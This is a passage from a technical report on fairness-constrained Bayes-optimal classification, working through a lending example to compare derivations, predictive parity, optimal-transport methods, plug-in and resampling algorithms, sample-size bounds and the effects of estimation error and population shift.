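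*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) uses optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Each group starts with a distribution of η, and the bank has to move every applicant to 0 (refuse) or 1 (lend). The cost of each move is its chance of error, which is 1 − η for a move to 1 and η for a move to 0, so the plan with the lowest total cost has the lowest error rate. If a given share of a group has to end up at 1, that plan moves the people with the highest η there. This gives a cut-off without assuming one.

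The theorem of Xian and colleagues covers every level of disparity from 0 to 1, although the preprint describes transport methods as producing perfectly fair classifiers. The theorem needs no condition on ties, because a transport plan can split tied applicants. It also allows more than two labels, such as refusing, lending at a high rate and lending at a low rate, which the lemma in its usual form does not. But it covers only demographic parity and requires access to group membership.

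The transport view also shows that parity requires no loss of accuracy if η has the same distribution in every group, because the most accurate rule then selects the same share of each. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. Suppose that everyone in one group has a 60% chance of repaying, while in the other group 60% are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default. Both base rates are 60%, but the most accurate rule lends to all of the first group and to only 60% of the second.

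| Derivation | Fairness criteria | Disparity levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Demographic parity, predictive equality | Zero, with a remark on others | Form of the rule |
| Menon and Williamson | Demographic parity, equality of opportunity | Any | Cut-offs for a given λ |
| Chzhen and colleagues | Equality of opportunity | Zero | Cut-offs and an equation for θ |
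| Schreuder and Chzhen | Demographic parity | Zero | Cut-offs, with optional referral |
| Chen and colleagues | Demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalised odds | Any | Decisions to reverse, given the multipliers |
| Xian and colleagues | Demographic parity | Any | Transport plan for each group |
| Zeng and colleagues | Any linear measure | Any | Cut-offs and t as a function of δ |

### The Lagrangian argument

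A few lines of standard optimisation theory give the same rule. Suppose the unconstrained disparity is above δ. Take a positive t for which f_t has a disparity of exactly δ, and let f be any classifier within the limit. Then

accuracy(f) ≤ accuracy(f) + t·(δ − Dis(f)) ≤ accuracy(f_t) + t·(δ − Dis(f_t)) = accuracy(f_t).

The first step holds because f is within the limit, so the bracket is not negative. The second holds because, as shown earlier, f_t maximises accuracy minus t times disparity. The last bracket is zero.

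This is the proof of the lemma in different notation. The second step is the inequality (f* − f)·(φ_0 − cφ_1) ≥ 0 summed over all applicants. Yang and colleagues use the Lagrangian without mentioning Neyman and Pearson, so the lemma is not needed.

The lemma is still useful. A Lagrangian argument has to establish that a suitable multiplier exists, which takes some care when there are infinitely many kinds of applicant. Lehmann's version of the lemma, used earlier, already guarantees this. It also specifies how to treat tied applicants, which minimising error + t × disparity leaves open.

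Zeng and colleagues' more important advance seems to be defining a linear disparity measure and finding the formula that links the multiplier to δ. They could have proved the result with or without the lemma. But anyone who knows the lemma will look for linearity first, and the method stops working when the disparity measure is not linear.

### Predictive parity

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't directly observe its true positive rate. It can observe what share of its borrowers repay, and predictive parity requires this share to be the same in every group. In criminal justice, predictive parity requires that defendants whom a score labels high-risk reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. The company behind COMPAS defended its score on these grounds.

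The example lender's unconstrained rule fails the test. Its borrowers repay 75% of the time in group 1 and 65% in group 0, although the cut-off is 1/2 for both groups and η is exactly right for everyone. The rates differ because η reaches higher values in group 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that averages above a cut-off are a poor guide to the cut-off itself, so unequal repayment rates are weak evidence that a bank has applied unequal standards.

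For group a, the repayment rate among borrowers is

PPV_a(f) = E[f(X,a)·η_a(X) | A = a] / E[f(X,a) | A = a],

where PPV stands for positive predictive value. The numerator and the denominator are both linear in f, but the ratio is not. If the lender approves everybody in group 1, 50% of them repay. If it approves only those with η above 0.8, 90% repay. Using each rule for half of the applicants gives a repayment rate of 57% instead of 70%, because the first rule makes five times as many loans. No fixed weight w(x,a) can reproduce this.

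Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, conclude that the Neyman-Pearson argument no longer works, and construct a long proof by cases instead. They find that every optimal classifier has one ordinary cut-off per group if

the lowest repayment rate among borrowers under the unconstrained rule ≥ the highest base rate,

where both the minimum and the maximum are over groups. The condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds the cost c of a bad loan, because everyone the unconstrained rule accepts has η of at least c. It therefore suits lenders who fear defaults, and employers with far fewer jobs than qualified applicants.

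There is a way to see why the condition matters that does use the lemma. Suppose the bank first decides that borrowers in both groups must repay at some rate q above 1/2. The requirement for group a becomes

E[f(X,a)·(η_a(X) − q) | A = a] = 0,

which is linear. Each loan now adds 2q − 1 to the number of correct decisions on average, so the bank wants to make as many loans as it can. If q is above the group's base rate, it has to exclude people from the bottom until the average rises to q, which is an ordinary cut-off. If q is below the base rate, it has to exclude people from the top until the average falls to q.

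The condition rules out the second case. As long as q is below every group's unconstrained repayment rate, raising q brings every group closer to its unconstrained optimum. The best q is therefore at least the lowest of these rates and so, by the condition, at least as high as every base rate.

The example lender meets the condition, since its lowest repayment rate is 65% and its highest base rate is 50%.

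| Rule | Cut-offs (group 1, group 0) | Repayment rates | Loan rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.5, 0.5 | 75%, 65% | 50%, 37.5% |
| Predictive parity | 0.452, 0.652 | 72.6%, 72.6% | 54.8%, 18.5% |

Predictive parity moves both cut-offs in the opposite direction from the other limits in this report. It makes loans harder to get in the group that already received fewer, and the gap in approval rates grows from 12.5 to 36 percentage points. It also adds 76 errors per 10,000 applicants, compared with 21 for demographic parity.

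### When the bank refuses its best applicants

Suppose 95% of applicants are in group 1, with η uniform on [0, 1], and 5% are in group 0, with η uniform on [0.7, 1]. Group 0 has a base rate of 85%, but group 1 applicants who receive loans under the unconstrained rule repay 75% of the time, so the condition fails.

If the bank lends to everyone above a cut-off, borrowers in group 0 repay at least 85% of the time, wherever the cut-off is set. To match that rate, the bank must raise the cut-off in group 1 to 0.7, which adds 380 errors per 10,000 applicants. It makes fewer errors if it instead lowers the repayment rate in group 0, by refusing everyone in that group whose chance of repaying is above 86% (45% of the group), and sets the cut-off in group 1 at 0.564. Borrowers in both groups then repay 78% of the time, and the parity requirement adds only 235 errors per 10,000 applicants. If the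 bank has to lend to somebody in each group, this is the most accurate classifier with predictive parity.

Zeng and colleagues call this within-group unfairness, and prove that no optimal classifier has ordinary cut-offs once the less qualified group is large enough. Their bound is conservative, since in this example it requires group 1 to make up more than 99.5% of applicants, but refusing the best people in group 0 is already optimal when group 1's share is above about 89%. Such a rule is hard to defend, and a bank that simply used an optimiser to equalise repayment rates might not notice that it had produced one.

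Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, therefore first checks whether the condition holds on the data and gives a warning if it doesn't. Otherwise it tries a range of cut-offs for one group, finds the cut-offs that give the other groups the same repayment rate, and keeps the combination with the lowest cost. In simulations with 50,000 training cases, they raised one group's base rate from 0.2 to 0.6 and kept the other's at 0.2. The table gives the results on test data. Disparity is the absolute difference between each group's repayment rate and the overall rate, summed over groups.

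| Base rate of the first group | Disparity, unconstrained | Disparity, FairBayes-DPP | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, FairBayes-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.113 | 0.038 | 78.1% | 77.8% |

The true disparity in the first row is zero for both classifiers, so most of what remains after correction is probably sampling noise.

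On census incomes and COMPAS, the algorithm lowered disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, and statistical tests suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs, the experiments compared men and women on 27 labels. For "attractive", disparity fell from 0.169 to 0.075 and accuracy from 82.6% to 82.5%. For "big lips", disparity fell from 0.115 to 0.023, but accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. One label, "young", violated the condition. The experiments compared the algorithm only with unconstrained learning, so they show that the correction works, but not that it works better than other ways of achieving predictive parity.

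### Searching over the common value

The 80% rule also uses a ratio, but it avoids this trouble because the number 0.8 is known in advance, whereas predictive parity compares two ratios whose common value is unknown. As shown earlier, the 80% rule amounts to a linear limit on loan rates, and Menon and Williamson proved an equivalent result in terms of guessing costs. For the example lender, the rule moves the cut-offs only to 0.5035 and 0.482, because the lender's ratio starts at 75%.

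Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, deal with a broad class of such measures, which they call linear-fractional because each is one linear quantity divided by another. The class includes the repayment rate among borrowers and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Their method replaces the comparison between groups with fixed bounds for each group. If repayment rates must lie between 70% and 75%, for example, multiplying by the denominator gives two linear limits per group:

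- E[f(X,a)·(η_a(X) − 0.70) | A = a] ≥ 0
- E[f(X,a)·(η_a(X) − 0.75) | A = a] ≤ 0.

For any classifier that meets these bounds, the lowest repayment rate is at least 93% of the highest. Solving the problem for a family of bounds and keeping the best answer gives an approximately optimal classifier. Celis and colleagues believe theirs was the first method to handle predictive parity with a proven guarantee.

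Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, limit differences instead. The groups' repayment rates differ by at most δ exactly when some central value q lies within δ/2 of all of them. For a fixed q, the problem is a linear programme in the groups' true and false positive rates, so they solve it for each q on a grid. With a tolerance of 0.05, the best q for the example lender is about 0.713, and the limit adds 19 errors per 10,000 applicants instead of 76. Each further ratio adds a dimension to the grid. On COMPAS and census income data, the method kept approximate demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

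Jiang and Dobriban cite Celis and colleagues for the claim that some rule with one ordinary cut-off per group is always optimal under limits of this kind. The example with the highly qualified minority shows that the claim holds only under a condition. Jiang and Dobriban's own method avoids the problem by considering only mixtures of ordinary cut-offs. With accurate scores, such mixtures never have a true positive rate below the false positive rate, so borrowers never repay less often than their group as a whole. The method therefore never turns away the best applicants to lower an average. In the example, it would make the 380 additional errors instead, and most people would probably think that was right.

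### Whole distributions of scores

Many banks use a score to set interest rates or credit limits as well as to decide who gets a loan. Demographic parity for a score requires its whole distribution to be the same in each group, so that loan rates are equal at every cut-off. The lemma can't find such a score. It applies when f(x,a) enters every condition linearly, but the share of people whose score exceeds a cut-off is not linear in the scores. If an applicant scores 0.4 under one system and 0.8 under another, averaging the scores gives 0.6, so the applicant always passes a cut-off of 1/2, whereas linearity would require them to pass half the time.

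*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) solves this problem with optimal transport. A barycenter is the distribution with the smallest total distance to a given set of distributions. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes three steps: learn the distribution of scores in each group, find the barycenter of these distributions, and move each group's scores to it while changing them as little as possible. When scores are one-dimensional, this preserves everyone's rank within their group. An applicant's new score is the average of the groups' scores at the applicant's rank, weighted by group size.

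For the example lender, the median score is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, so the median applicant in either group receives a new score of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Every applicant's new score is 0.96 times the old one in group 1 and 1.2 times the old one in group 0.

Some researchers also measure disparity by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions, which is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. For this lender, it is 0.1. This distance also equals the size of the gap in loan rates averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, so a limit on it can allow a larger gap at the cut-off a bank uses. At a cut-off of 0.8, for example, this lender's gap is 0.2.

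At exact parity, the two theories give the same classifier. Lending to everyone whose new score is above 1/2 means using cut-offs of 0.521 and 0.417 on the old scores, the same ones that the lemma gave. This agreement holds in general because the optimal cut-offs under parity fall at the same rank in each group and have a weighted average of 1/2, and the new score is the weighted average of the old scores at each rank. If a bad loan costs c, the same argument holds with c in place of 1/2, so a bank that has computed the fair score can change c without solving the problem again.

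## How is the optimal classifier learned from data, and how close do the estimates come?

So far the bank has known η_a exactly. A real bank has only records of past applicants, which show their features, their group and whether they repaid. Zeng and colleagues give three algorithms that go from such records to the fair Bayes-optimal classifier under a bilinear limit. All three use the cut-off for group a derived earlier,

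H_a(t) = (1 + t·b_a)/(2 − t·s_a).

One applies it after training a model, one during training and one before.

### Moving the cut-offs after training

The Fair Plug-in Rule has four steps.

1. Fit any model that gives probabilities, such as logistic regression or a neural network. Call its estimate η̂_a(x).
2. Estimate p_a and p_{a,y} by the shares in the records, which gives a cut-off H_a(t) for each t.
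3. For a given t, predict 1 when η̂_a(x) > H_a(t), and measure the disparity of this rule on the data.
4. Search for the t closest to zero at which the measured disparity is within δ.

The search is easy because disparity never increases with t. If disparity is above δ at t = 0, the bank searches between 0 and 1, starting at the midpoint. If disparity there is above δ, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the interval, and otherwise it becomes the new upper end. The bank then tries the midpoint of the new interval, and so on. For the lender with 80% of its applicants in group 1 and a limit of 0.05 on demographic disparity, the first five values of t (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.031) are too high and the sixth (0.016) is too low. After 15 trials, the interval around the correct value of 0.02 is only 0.00003 wide.

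The 2024 preprint contains two misprints in this search. It uses half the interval's width, (t_max − t_min)/2, instead of the midpoint, and it lowers the upper end when the disparity is still too high. For this lender the printed version would never finish, because the trial values would settle near 1/3 and the interval would never become narrower than 0.5.

The formula for measuring disparity also looks wrong. The measured disparity should be the average of f(x,a)·w(x,a) over all records, with estimated weights. The preprint instead averages f·w within each group and subtracts one average from the other. The weights already include the sign and the group size, so the preprint's formula counts both twice. For the lender's unconstrained rule, it gives 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.375 × (−5) = 2.5, but the actual disparity is 0.125, and no disparity can exceed 1. The experiments must have used a correct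 version, because their disparities are close to the targets.

The bank has to train its model only once. If it later chooses a different δ, it repeats the search and keeps η̂.

### Changing what a mistake costs

Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification builds the disparity limit into the training. In group a, a bad loan costs H_a(t) and refusing a good borrower costs 1 − H_a(t). As with the cost c earlier, the cut-off that minimizes total cost equals the cost of a bad loan, H_a(t). The classifier with the lowest total cost therefore uses the right cut-off in each group, even though the training doesn't specify cut-offs. For the lender at exact demographic parity, a bad loan costs 0.521 in group 1 and 0.417 in group 0.

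Many standard training programs accept such costs as weights on the records. But the bank has to train a new classifier for every t it tries.

### Changing the data before training

Fair Up- and Down-Sampling changes the mix of training records and keeps the training method the same. In group a, it multiplies the number of people who repaid by 1 − H_a(t) and the number who defaulted by H_a(t), then scales both by a common factor that sets the size of the group. It samples records at random within each of the four combinations of group and label, so the distribution of features within each combination stays the same.

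To see why this works, write the odds of repaying for someone in group a with features x as

η/(1 − η) = (p_{a,1}/p_{a,0}) × P(x | a, Y = 1)/P(x | a, Y = 0).

The second factor is a likelihood ratio, and resampling does not affect it. Resampling multiplies the first factor by (1 − H_a)/H_a, so

new odds = old odds × (1 − H_a)/H_a.

An ordinary classifier trained on the new data predicts 1 when the new odds are above 1. This happens when the old odds are above H_a/(1 − H_a), or equivalently when η is above H_a. The usual cut-off of 1/2 on the new data therefore corresponds to the fair cut-off H_a on the old data.

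For the lender, 10,000 records would change as follows at exact demographic parity, if each group keeps its size.

| Records | Original | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 4,000 | 3,833 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 4,000 | 4,167 |
| Group 0, repaid | 800 | 966 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 1,200 | 1,034 |

An applicant in group 0 with a 41.7% chance of repaying had odds of 0.71. Resampling multiplies these by 1.4, which makes them 1.

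In the new data, 47.9% of group 1 and 48.3% of group 0 repaid. The two rates are close but not equal, so a bank that balanced the repayment rates in its records would miss the optimal rule. Similarly, some methods clean the training data until labels no longer depend on the group. Zeng and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on such data can still treat the groups differently, because the real applicants' features still depend on the group.

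Copying a record has the same effect on training as counting its errors twice, so resampling is close to the cost-sensitive method, though the choice of records adds some randomness. To reduce this randomness, Zeng and colleagues keep the previous sample when t changes and add or remove only as many records as the change requires.

Resampling also requires training a new classifier for each value of t. With neural networks, t is adjusted during training to save time. The network trains for a quarter of the planned time without any adjustment to t, which is then updated 15 times at regular intervals.

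### Results where the optimum is known

Zeng and colleagues first tested the algorithms on simulated data, for which they could calculate the optimal classifier. They trained on 10,000 cases and tested on 5,000. The features are normally distributed within each combination of group and label, with the same variance in every combination, so the optimal rule is linear in the features. This makes the test easy, because logistic regression is exactly the right kind of model.

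The preprint gives the shares of the four combinations as 0.49, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to 1.09. The 0.30 is probably a mistake for 0.21. The total would then be 1, group 1 would make up 70% of the population, and 70% of its members would have Y = 1.

The table shows the results of the plug-in rule, with the standard deviation of the disparity in brackets. The other two algorithms had the same accuracy to within 0.001.

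| Limit on | δ | Optimal accuracy | Accuracy, plug-in | Disparity, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0 | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.013 (0.010) |
| DD | 0.10 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.100 (0.017) |
| DD | 0.20 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.200 (0.018) |
| DD | 0.30 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.300 (0.017) |
| DO | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.017 (0.013) |
| DO | 0.30 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.302 (0.025) |
| PD | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.020 (0.015) |
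| PD | 0.30 | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.297 (0.024) |

The estimates match the optimum almost everywhere. At δ = 0 the measured disparity is above zero, but this may reflect random variation rather than a failure of the method. If the signed disparity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.017, as it does around the target at δ = 0.10, its absolute value averages 0.013 or 0.014. Much of that variation comes from the test set. With 3,500 test cases in one group and 1,500 in the other, even a fixed classifier's measured disparity would have a standard deviation of about 0.015.

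The largest gap in accuracy, 0.727 against 0.722 at exact demographic parity, may come from another misprint. Since the trade-off function is convex, each equal reduction in disparity should lower accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The printed optimum falls by 0.007, then 0.010, then 0.009 as δ goes from 0.30 to 0 in equal steps. If the last value were 0.722, the drops would be 0.007, 0.010 and 0.014, as expected. Rounding could just about explain the printed figures too.

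### Results on real data

The task on the real datasets is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (AdultCensus), whether a defendant reoffends (COMPAS) or whether a law school admits a student (LawSchool). The protected attribute is gender in AdultCensus and whether a person is white in the other two. Zeng and colleagues trained a small neural network on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. The next table gives the average demographic disparity on the test data, with standard deviations in brackets.

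| Dataset | Target δ | Resampling | Cost-sensitive | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdultCensus | 0 | 0.008 (0.005) | 0.017 (0.020) | 0.006 (0.004) |
| AdultCensus | 0.08 | 0.075 (0.012) | 0.079 (0.011) | 0.082 (0.011) |
| AdultCensus | 0.16 | 0.154 (0.010) | 0.159 (0.007) | 0.158 (0.007) |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.030 (0.024) | 0.034 (0.027) | 0.030 (0.022) |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.056 (0.029) | 0.087 (0.047) | 0.062 (0.034) |
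| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.227 (0.035) | 0.229 (0.036) | 0.233 (0.033) |
| LawSchool | 0 | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.004 (0.003) |
| LawSchool | 0.016 | 0.018 (0.007) | 0.021 (0.008) | 0.016 (0.005) |
| LawSchool | 0.064 | 0.063 (0.006) | 0.065 (0.007) | 0.063 (0.005) |

(The preprint prints three of the LawSchool targets as 0.0016, 0.48 and 0.64. The achieved disparities show that they should be 0.016, 0.048 and 0.064.)

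On average, the algorithms come close to the target disparity, with one clear exception. On COMPAS, the cost-sensitive method had a disparity of 0.087 when the target was 0.06. With 50 splits, a miss that large is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is that the method chooses t while the network is still changing, so the chosen t may not give the final network the target disparity.

Averages also don't show how often a single classifier breaks the limit. The plug-in rule's average of 0.062 on COMPAS is almost exactly the target of 0.06, but with a standard deviation of 0.034, about half of the runs must have exceeded the target and roughly one in eight must have exceeded 0.10. Some of that variation is noise in the test data, but a regulator auditing the bank will also have noisy data.

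Zeng and colleagues also compared their algorithms with six earlier methods. Among the methods that change the data, resampling had the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity. Disparate Impact Remover, which aligns the distributions of the two groups, was accurate but did not get close to zero disparity. FAWOS, which creates extra positive cases in the disadvantaged group, lost more accuracy at every level of disparity because it uses proportions from a rule of thumb instead of those derived above.

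Among the methods that change the training, the cost-sensitive algorithm did better than the other two methods on COMPAS and about as well on the other datasets. One of the other methods adds a smooth approximation of the disparity to the training objective, and its accuracy dropped suddenly near zero disparity. The other trains the classifier against an adversary that predicts the group from the classifier's predictions, and it never came close to parity.

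The plug-in rule did about as well as the bias-score and optimal transport methods described earlier, which also correct a trained model. The theory predicts this, since all three estimate the same classifier. The plug-in rule's advantages are therefore its simplicity and the range of fairness measures it handles.

### How fast the error can shrink

These experiments do not show how much better another algorithm could do with the same records. Zeng and colleagues answer that question for demographic disparity in their 2024 paper on finite samples.

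They first need a way to score an estimated classifier. The number of errors above the optimum is not enough, because a classifier that breaks the limit can make fewer errors than the best one within it. When the limit binds and group 1 has the advantage, they therefore charge for the excess disparity at the price t:

excess risk = R(f) − T(δ) + t(δ)·(DD(f) − δ).

The excess risk is never negative, because the optimal classifier minimises error + t × disparity. Suppose the example lender must meet δ = 0.05 but keeps its ordinary rule. It makes 7.5 fewer errors per 10,000 applicants than the optimal fair rule, but its disparity is 0.075 too high, which adds a penalty of 0.02 × 0.075, equivalent to 15 errors per 10,000. Its excess risk is therefore 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 per 10,000.

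They then prove a minimax lower bound, which limits what any method can achieve in the least favourable population of a given kind. With n records and a binding limit, the expected excess risk there is at least a constant times

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

Here d is the number of features, and β measures how smooth η_a is. The share of applicants within a distance ε of the cut-offs is about ε^γ, so a large γ means that very few applicants are close to them.

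The first term is the same as in classification without a fairness limit, and comes from the difficulty of estimating η_a. The second comes from estimating t, and a rough calculation shows where the exponent originates. A sample of n records determines the disparity to within about n^(−1/2). Moving t by ε changes the disparity by about ε^γ, so the bank can locate t only to within about n^(−1/(2γ)). An error of ε in t changes the decisions for a share ε^γ of applicants, at a cost of up to about ε each. The total is ε^(γ+1), which gives the second term. (In one of the paper's conditions, the exponent of ε is printed as 1/γ where this argument needs γ. With 1/γ, the condition would contradict another one whenever γ is above 1.)

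In the example, the chances of repaying are spread evenly, so γ = 1. The second term is then 1/n, which shrinks faster than the first for any d and β. So the disparity limit lowers the best classifier's accuracy without making that classifier noticeably harder to learn. The number of features matters much more. With β = 1, the first term is n^(−1/2) for two features, so halving it takes four times as many records. For ten features it is n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many.

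The second term is larger only if γ > 1 + d/(2β). Ordinary classification is easy when almost nobody is near the cut-off, because the bank knows that the cut-off is 1/2. Under a disparity limit, the bank has to find the cut-offs, which is harder when almost nobody is near them because moving them barely changes the disparity. When the disparity instead jumps from above δ to below it, as it can with ties, the correct t is easy to recognise and the second term disappears.

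Zeng and colleagues also give an algorithm, FairBayes-DDP+, whose excess risk shrinks at the rate of the lower bound, so no method can guarantee a faster rate. It is a plug-in rule with two additions. It checks whether the disparity jumps near δ by also searching for t at slightly higher and lower targets. It also treats applicants as tied if their estimated η is very close to the cut-off, and randomises among them if necessary. Otherwise, small errors in η̂ would put truly tied applicants on either side of the cut-off unpredictably.

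In simulations with a target of zero disparity, the results improved with the number of training records as follows.

| Training records | Excess risk | Absolute disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 6,400 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

On census data with only three features (age, years of education and weekly working hours), the algorithm reached an accuracy of 79.1% with a disparity of 0.008 at δ = 0. The bias-score and transport methods both reached 79.0%, with disparities of 0.007 and 0.008. Adversarial training was more accurate, at 79.9%, but left a disparity of 0.055.

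### When each person's data are a curve

If a person's features are a whole curve, the number of features is infinite and the rate above gives no guarantee. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* handles this case by assuming more about the data. It models the curves as Gaussian processes, which extend the normal distribution to curves. It also assumes that, within each group, the curves of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 have different means but vary around them in the same way.

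Its algorithm, Fair-FLDA, splits each curve into components. Let ζ_j be a person's score on component j, λ_j the variance of that score, and θ_{1,j} and θ_{0,j} its means for the two labels. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

Σ_j (θ_{1,j} − θ_{0,j})·(ζ_j − (θ_{1,j} + θ_{0,j})/2)/λ_j.

Each component shows which of the two means the person is closer to, and it counts for more if the means are far apart and the scores vary little. The algorithm estimates all these quantities and predicts 1 when the likelihood ratio is above (p_{a,0}/p_{a,1}) × H_a/(1 − H_a). This is the condition from the resampling argument, rearranged to put the likelihood ratio on one side.

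The paper proves that Fair-FLDA keeps the disparity within the chosen limit with high probability, and it bounds the classifier's excess error, with a separate term for the error added by enforcing fairness. Without a fairness limit, the result gives a new error bound for ordinary classification of curves. Experiments on simulated and real data support the theory.

The theory does not cover one case, which can arise only with infinitely many components. Each component may add a little evidence, and the total may grow without limit, so that the label can be determined from the curves with certainty. The likelihood ratio then does not exist. Limits on opportunity and predictive disparity would be easy to meet in this case, since a perfect predictor satisfies both.

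### Staying within the limit with small groups

Zeng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the disparity of FairBayes-DDP+ exceeds δ by at most an amount of order n^(−1/2). Unlike the bound on accuracy, this bound does not get worse with more features. The bank can measure the demographic disparity of any rule, accurate or not, just by counting how many people in each group get loans.

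The constant depends on the size of the groups. If n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of records in the two groups and r_1 and r_0 are the loan rates, the standard error of the measured disparity of a fixed rule is

√( r_1(1 − r_1)/n_1 + r_0(1 − r_0)/n_0 ).

The example lender has 8,000 records from group 1 and 2,000 from group 0, and at δ = 0.05 the standard error is about 0.012. The smaller group contributes 80% of the variance. To be 95% sure that its true disparity is below 0.05, the lender should aim for about 0.03, which adds about 5 errors per 10,000 applicants. If the lender had only 1,000 records, 200 of them from group 0, the standard error would be about 0.04. Even if the lender then aimed for exact parity, its true disparity would be within 0.05 only about four times in five.

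This calculation assumes that the bank chooses t with records it did not use to train the model. A flexible model can partly memorise its training data, so its disparity on that data may differ from its disparity on new applicants. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* therefore uses half the records to estimate η_a and the other half to find t.

That paper considers organisations such as hospitals that want to build a classifier together without revealing anyone's record. They find t from the switching points described earlier. At multiplier t, the demographic disparity is the share of group 1 whose switching points are above t minus the share of group 0 whose switching points are below it. Each hospital therefore only needs to report how many of its patients have switching points in each interval, with random noise added to protect them. The true disparity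 never rises with t, but the noise can make the estimated disparity rise, so the method then fits a sequence that never rises to the estimates. The disparity stays within the limit with high probability. The bound on the excess error has separate terms for the difficulty of the classification task, the fairness limit, and the effect of privacy on each.

When a group is small, holding back half the data leaves few of its examples for training. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, address this problem in medical imaging, where data are scarce and unbalanced and a missed diagnosis can be fatal. They train several classifiers, each required to satisfy the fairness limits, and combine their predictions. The method carefully reuses held-out data, so a large part doesn't have to be set aside permanently.

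Results on the data used to choose the cut-offs are weak evidence of how a rule will perform on new data. Jiang and Dobriban report these results separately and note that, on that data, their method meets the limits by design, or relaxes them as little as possible when it cannot meet them all. The risk of being misled depends on how many rules the bank chooses from. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) measures this by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best rule in a set can match labels assigned by coin toss. If even the best rule does hardly better than chance, every rule in the set performs about as well on new data as on the sample. With a fixed model and a single limit, the bank chooses only one number, t, so the risk is small. It grows when there are many labels or groups.

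### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

The plug-in rule is optimal if η̂ equals η. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* acknowledges that correcting a worse model can fail to give the best result, but cites a study by Cruz and Hardt suggesting that this rarely happens in real data.

The harm from an estimation error depends on whether it changes the ranking of people within a group. If the lender's model understates every chance of repaying in group 0 by a tenth, so that η̂_0 = 0.9·η_0, the search at exact demographic parity gives t = 0.047 instead of 0.033. The larger multiplier offsets the low estimates, and the true disparity is exactly zero. The rule makes fewer than one additional error per 10,000 applicants compared with the optimal rule, because the model still ranks the people in each group correctly. If the model ranked them wrongly, no choice of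 t could restore the lost accuracy, but the lender could still equalise the loan rates.

A limit on opportunity gives less protection. The weight w_DO contains η_a, so the plug-in estimate of the disparity relies on the same faulty model. In this example, the estimate understates the true positive rate of group 0 by a tenth. When the bank believes the two rates are equal, they are really 70% in group 1 and 77% in group 0. The bank could avoid this error by counting how many of the people who repaid would have received a loan under the rule.

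Even that requires labels, and a bank has labels only for people it lent money to. Its estimates are likely to be worst for the kinds of applicants it used to refuse. A fair rule that lowers the cut-off for group 0 starts lending to exactly these applicants.

### When the population changes

A classifier that meets the limit today may not meet it next year. The consequences depend on what changes.

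Suppose group 0 grows from 20% to 40% of the lender's applicants, while the mix of applicants within each group stays the same. With the cut-offs for δ = 0.05, each group's loan rate does not change, so the disparity is still 0.05. The most accurate cut-offs at that disparity are now 0.526 and 0.461 instead of 0.5125 and 0.45, because the best shift for each group depends on its size. But keeping the old cut-offs adds fewer than two errors per 10,000 applicants.

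A change within a group is more serious. If a local recession reduces the highest chance of repaying in group 0 from 80% to 70%, and the distribution is still uniform, a bank using the old cut-offs would lend to only 36% of that group. The disparity would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, and the bank would need cut-offs of about 0.524 and 0.402 to bring it back to 0.05.

The bank can notice a rise in demographic disparity immediately, because it knows each applicant's group and its own decisions. As long as the model's probabilities are still right, the bank can use recent applicants to search for a new t without waiting to see who repays. If the limit is on opportunity or predictive disparity, the bank may not find out that the disparity has risen until the loans fall due.
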